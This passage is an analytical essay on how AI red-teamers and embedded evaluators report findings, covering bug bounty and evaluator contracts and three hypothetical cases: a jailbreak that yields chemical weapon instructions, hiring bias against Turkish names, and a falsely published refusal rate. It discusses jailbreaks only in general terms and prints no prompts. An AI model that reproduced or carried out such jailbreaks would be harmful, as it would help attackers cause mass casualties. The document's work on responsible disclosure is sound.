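A duty to report can exist without control over publication. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks comes close to this. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who describe these terms, think public pressure explains them better than the nature of the risk does. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government reportedly got access to Fable 5 suspended over the model's cyber abilities, and it still tightly restricts its bounty for biological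 and chemical jailbreaks.

That difference may be better justified than they allow, because a working recipe for a pathogen could stay dangerous for decades. Their own proposal sensibly limits the non-disclosure agreement to full prompts and harmful outputs. A researcher could describe her work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable period has passed, and she could notify governments and other developers at any time.

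When researchers work inside AI companies, the companies can easily end up controlling what the researchers report publicly. In METR and Redwood's summer 2026 pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a summary that OpenAI could redact, according to The Straits Times.

Apollo got better terms in November, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm it.

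These terms separate reporting from control fairly well for conclusions but much less well for evidence. They also rely on OpenAI to apply the word "confidential" honestly. Almost anything embarrassing that an assessor learns inside a company is non-public, so a company that wants to remove a finding because it looks bad can cite confidentiality and will rarely need to admit the real reason.

A reporting requirement tells a developer which findings to suppress, but the power to suppress them comes from other terms. If the researcher's contract fixes a publication date and lets her tell others, the developer can use her report to repair the model or prepare a rebuttal, but it can't silence her except by ending her access. A developer always has that power over a private model, with or without a reporting clause.

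Developers' promises also tend to be simpler than their contracts. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but a month later the company told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports.

Academic freedom is a strong objection to requiring the company's approval, but only a mild one to requiring researchers to report their results. In 2022, J. Nathan Matias, Susan Benesch, Rebekah Tromble and others founded a coalition for independent technology research, arguing that such research can "hold power accountable" (*How to Defend Independent Technology Research from Corporate and Political Opposition*, Tech Policy Press, 2024). A researcher who has to send the company her results can still choose her question and publish unwelcome findings, but if she needs its approval, she can't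 be sure of doing either.

### Three findings

The balance between these arguments depends on what the researcher has found. The delays below are judgements about what would be reasonable for a released model, not existing rules.

| Finding | Who should hear first | Reasonable delay before publication |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that yields chemical weapon instructions | Every affected developer, and a public authority | Several weeks for the failure itself; possibly forever for the method |
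| Lower scores for job applicants with Turkish names | The developer, with a warning to employers soon after | A few days |
| A published refusal rate that is false | The developer, plus an authority if the evidence suggests deceit | A week or two |

#### A dangerous capability

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes three companies' models explain how to produce a chemical weapon. The case for reporting is strongest here because the possible harm is enormous, the companies can do something about it, and sending an email takes her very little effort. Objections about consent and unpaid work hardly matter in this case, and she should tell each company even if its terms are unfair.

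A researcher also has good reason to delay disclosure. Disclosure helps users and businesses that build on a model, but it also shows attackers flaws that nobody has fixed, as *To Err is AI* (2024) points out in its account of a public exercise in reporting model flaws. Biologists have faced the same choice. In 2012 the journal *Nature* considered redacting parts of a paper on how avian flu could spread between mammals, an example the Partnership on AI uses in its work on publication norms. The Partnership also notes how hard it is to find the right people to warn without announcing that the danger exists.

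If one company doesn't reply, the researcher could go to a government institute or use FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released in July 2026 to send reports into CERT/CC's coordination process. She shouldn't post the prompt online to get the company's attention. If her contract forbids reporting to these outside groups, the harm-preventing view would probably justify breaking it, since a confidential warning could prevent deaths and would expose few legitimate secrets. It would not justify publishing the recipe. Once the companies have had several weeks to act, she should be able to tell the public that the safeguards failed, even if it is never safe to publish how.

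#### Biased outputs

Now suppose she finds that a model scores otherwise identical job applications 8% lower when the applicant has a Turkish name. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) treats security and privacy flaws as objective, but treats ethical flaws, such as societal bias, as subjective. It also distinguishes one-off errors, which fall within a model's expected error rate, from systematic errors that changes to the data might correct. She should test enough applications to show a pattern, because the developer could learn almost nothing from one unfair score.

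She should still report the bias to the developer, who may be able to reduce it for everyone. But employers can also stop using the model immediately, and rejected applicants can ask for a human to review their applications, so the argument from harm prevention supports telling employers and applicants quickly. Hardly anyone could misuse the finding, since an employer who wants to discriminate can already do so without it.

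Delay would be harmful, because the model might reject more applicants every week. The developer could reasonably ask for a few days to check whether the researcher used an outdated version or an unusual setting. It might also argue that her measure of fairness is wrong. That objection deserves a public reply, because the developer has no more right than the applicants to decide what counts as fair.

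If she sends the company the full list of names, there is a serious risk that it will train the model to treat only those names equally, leaving Polish or Nigerian applicants no better off. She would be wise to keep some names back.

Whistleblowing can also be justified because it increases people's autonomy, and this justification fits this case better than preventing catastrophe does. Applicants and employers can't make a sensible choice about a tool if nobody has told them it is biased.

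#### A false safety claim

Suppose a developer's system card states that a model refuses 99% of requests for help with self-harm, but a researcher repeats the published test on the same version and finds that it refuses only 83%. A parent or a school may have chosen the product because of the 99% figure.

She should tell the developer before publishing, mainly to check her accuracy. The developer might have used a different scoring rule, or she might have misread its method. A week or two is enough to find out. She has no security reason to wait longer, because she can publish the refusal rate without any of the prompts that got past the safeguards. Before contacting the developer, she should save a dated copy of the system card, in case the developer quietly corrects it and then says she has nothing to report.

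The company also has a stronger motive to interfere than in the other two cases, because the finding damages its credibility as well as its product. An approval right is most harmful here. In the Boots case, the company had a similar motive and did interfere.

If the developer made an honest mistake, a prompt public correction may be enough. But if internal documents show that the developer knew the true figure was 83%, an assessor who saw them has found deceit, and she should be free to go to a public authority before telling the developer. Early notice might lead the developer to pressure witnesses or restrict her access to the records. If the developer had also cited her work in the system card, Davis's argument from complicity would give her a particular duty to correct the impression she had helped create.

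Real disputes are usually less clear. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 claim of very low risk. The claim might still have been true for reasons Anthropic failed to set out. Prior notice is especially useful here, because the company may have better evidence that it hasn't published. But if it can't produce that evidence within a couple of weeks, readers should learn that the claim lacks support, even if the two sides still disagree about whether it is true.
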